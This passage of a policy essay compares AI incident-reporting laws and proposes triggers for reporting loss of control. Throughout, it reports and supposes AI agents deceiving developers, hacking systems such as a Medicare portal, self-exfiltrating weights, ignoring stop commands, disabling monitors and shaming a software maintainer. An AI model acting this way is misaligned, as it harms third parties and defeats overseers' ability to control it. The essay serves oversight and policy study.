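| SB 53 | No report | No report | Report within 15 days if the agents deceived the developer and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |
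| RAISE Act | No report | No report | Same test as SB 53, but within 72 hours |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Counts as loss of control | Does not count, because no AI system misbehaved | Counts as loss of control |

The rules differ on all three cases. The bill covers the least serious event but not the theft, which only the Code clearly makes reportable. The state laws might require a report about a rogue deployment that the company had already stopped, but not about a stolen model that nobody can retrieve.

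Small changes in the facts would alter some of these answers. If the agent had broken into the website instead of posting on it, the Code's deadline for cyberattacks might apply. In the third case, an agent that started its extra instances through the company's normal service might never touch the stored weights. If it loaded the weights itself, that could count as "self-exfiltration", which the Code defines to include accessing weights as well as transferring them.

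Even the Code's rule on theft is open to challenge, because when the Code uses a term that the EU's AI Act defines, the Act's definition prevails. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Act's definition of a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or violations of fundamental rights. A company could argue that a theft with none of these effects isn't a serious incident, even though the Code gives a deadline for it.

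### What companies disclosed in 2026

These distinctions became important once agents reached real systems. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe how slowly some companies told those affected. After one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

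No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' definition, which Illinois has also largely adopted. All of these events would easily have counted as loss of control under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but it is not a reporting law.

The strongest argument for a low trigger is that other people may be able to act on incomplete information. OpenAI later apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. An early warning would have let the portal's operators look for damage themselves. Another argument is that evidence disappears. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission is concerned that records of what led to an incident are often scattered, and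 that companies may lose or overwrite them before they learn of the incident.

However, a low trigger could produce more reports than officials can read, and serious ones could easily get lost among the rest. If the developer in the earlier example had to report each of its 3,650 runaway sessions a year, and each report took two hours to review, that one company would keep about four officials busy full-time. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's AI oversight office only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

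False alarms are also a risk. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot getting around one of its safeguards is technically a loss of control. Stix and colleagues worry that officials who hear the term used for minor events will come to see the larger threat as speculative. This is a good reason not to announce every runaway session as a loss of control, but a weaker reason not to report it. Both state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, so officials can learn of an event without alarming the public.

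Companies may still fear what happens after they report. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, although Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the AI Act required this. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The Commission maintains that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will necessarily hold in practice. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file. A lower trigger may produce few extra reports if companies expect each one to lead to an investigation.

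### Triggers that do not wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues studied when a government should tell other countries about an AI incident. They reviewed SB 53, the AI Act, the Code and reporting rules from other industries, and derived eight criteria, including the severity of the harm and whether it could spread across borders or be reversed. They then applied the criteria to ten incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents warranted an international response, two warranted an alert to share information or offer support, and three warranted no action. One of the two that warranted an alert involved an agent that published a blog post shaming a matplotlib maintainer.

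Rules that require confirmed harm can lead to a theft of weights being reported too late. The developer may know that someone has taken the weights but can't see what the thieves do with them, and the victims of a later attack may not know which model caused it. Neither has enough information to report that the theft led to an injury, which is what triggers the duty in California and New York.

Gomez and colleagues propose that some events should trigger an immediate response before any harm is confirmed. These include the theft of weights that could significantly help criminals once they remove the safeguards, and an AI system evading its developer's control. The threshold for harm would therefore be low when a developer loses control of dangerous weights or of its agents, while an isolated failure of one instance would usually have to meet the ordinary tests of severity and spread.

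Applying the second trigger still requires a definition of "evaded". The three-day rogue deployment evaded control until staff noticed it, but they then stopped it easily. Gomez and colleagues find that definitions of loss of control, large-scale manipulation and psychological harm are immature because people don't yet understand well how incidents unfold or what harm they do. They also find that severity scales lack adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm. Loss of control has a similar problem, because a scale that counts only deaths, injuries and damage gives a score of zero to both a rogue deployment that lasts three days and one that survives three months of attempts to stop it.

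Existing scales fill only part of this gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels rank the behavior of AI systems, while Gruetzemacher's emergency classes rank how much infrastructure a response would disrupt. A reporting rule needs criteria that an engineer can check quickly at any hour. Gomez and colleagues recommend preparing measurable proxies for legal terms in advance. For "materially increased catastrophic risk", for instance, a regulator might ask whether agents disabled a monitor or kept running for an hour after a stop command.

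They also recommend looking for clusters of small incidents with a common cause, which would make a low trigger more manageable. If the 3,650 runaway sessions came from 12 faults, the developer could file 12 reports and update the session count in each. Regulators would also learn about near misses. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report them. The Code requests data on near misses only when they appear connected to a serious incident.

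The states may be slow to correct their triggers. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to certain definitions every year, but these determine which models and developers the law covers, not which incidents developers must report. New York's oversight office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. Somani and colleagues want governments to agree with developers on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it.

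### Matching duties to the people who can act

Another way to limit the burden would be to assign each level to whoever normally controls it. Operators would handle lost instances, developers would handle lost weights and deployments, and governments would handle threats to society's ability to stop a system. None of the four texts divides responsibility this way. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the developer to report at every level, though the public may also submit reports.

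The division makes sense for stopping a system. The engineer with the runaway deletion job can act faster than a regulator. A developer is best placed to notice a theft of its weights. Under the Code, it should keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights and set up alerts for when those weights are copied to other devices. Only governments are likely to have the authority to disconnect networks or order several companies to shut down at once.

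It works less well for reporting, because the operator of one session may not recognise a wider problem. An engineer who sees the coding agent ignore one stop command might reasonably blame a bug, even if the developer has received 500 similar complaints that morning. Operators would therefore need to tell the developer about all failures, including those they had already dealt with, and the developer would need to look for common causes.

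Published weights make that arrangement harder to maintain. A stranger might retrain a downloaded model, connect it to new tools and lose control of it without the original developer finding out. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should involve everyone in the chain between the developer and the user. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the governor and legislators agreed that a developer reporting on a model someone else had modified could state the limits of its knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This is fair to the developer, but the person who modified the model may know much more about what happened.

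Some cases also involve parties outside this division. Hugging Face detected and contained OpenAI's agents although it was neither their operator nor their developer. If only the operator and developer had been given a duty to act, the plan would have left out the organisation best able to stop the attack. It would be better to give that duty to whoever can stop the system. Whoever first has good reason to suspect a loss of control should report it to those who might need to act next. Whoever reports it should remain responsible until the recipient confirms that it has taken over, so an email to a general inbox would not be enough.

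A state reporting law can also fail to get warnings to other countries. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law allows officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or victims. OpenAI could therefore have met its legal duty before anyone warned Australia.

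Reporting rules don't ensure that anyone will stop the system. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their own plans for responding to critical safety incidents, so the response depends heavily on what those plans contain. New York may go further. According to Spangler, the governor has suggested that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". A kill switch could stop the coding agent on its developer's servers, but not a stolen copy running elsewhere. The authorities would have to find that copy before they could stop it, and they are more likely to find it if the developer reports the theft before anyone gets hurt.
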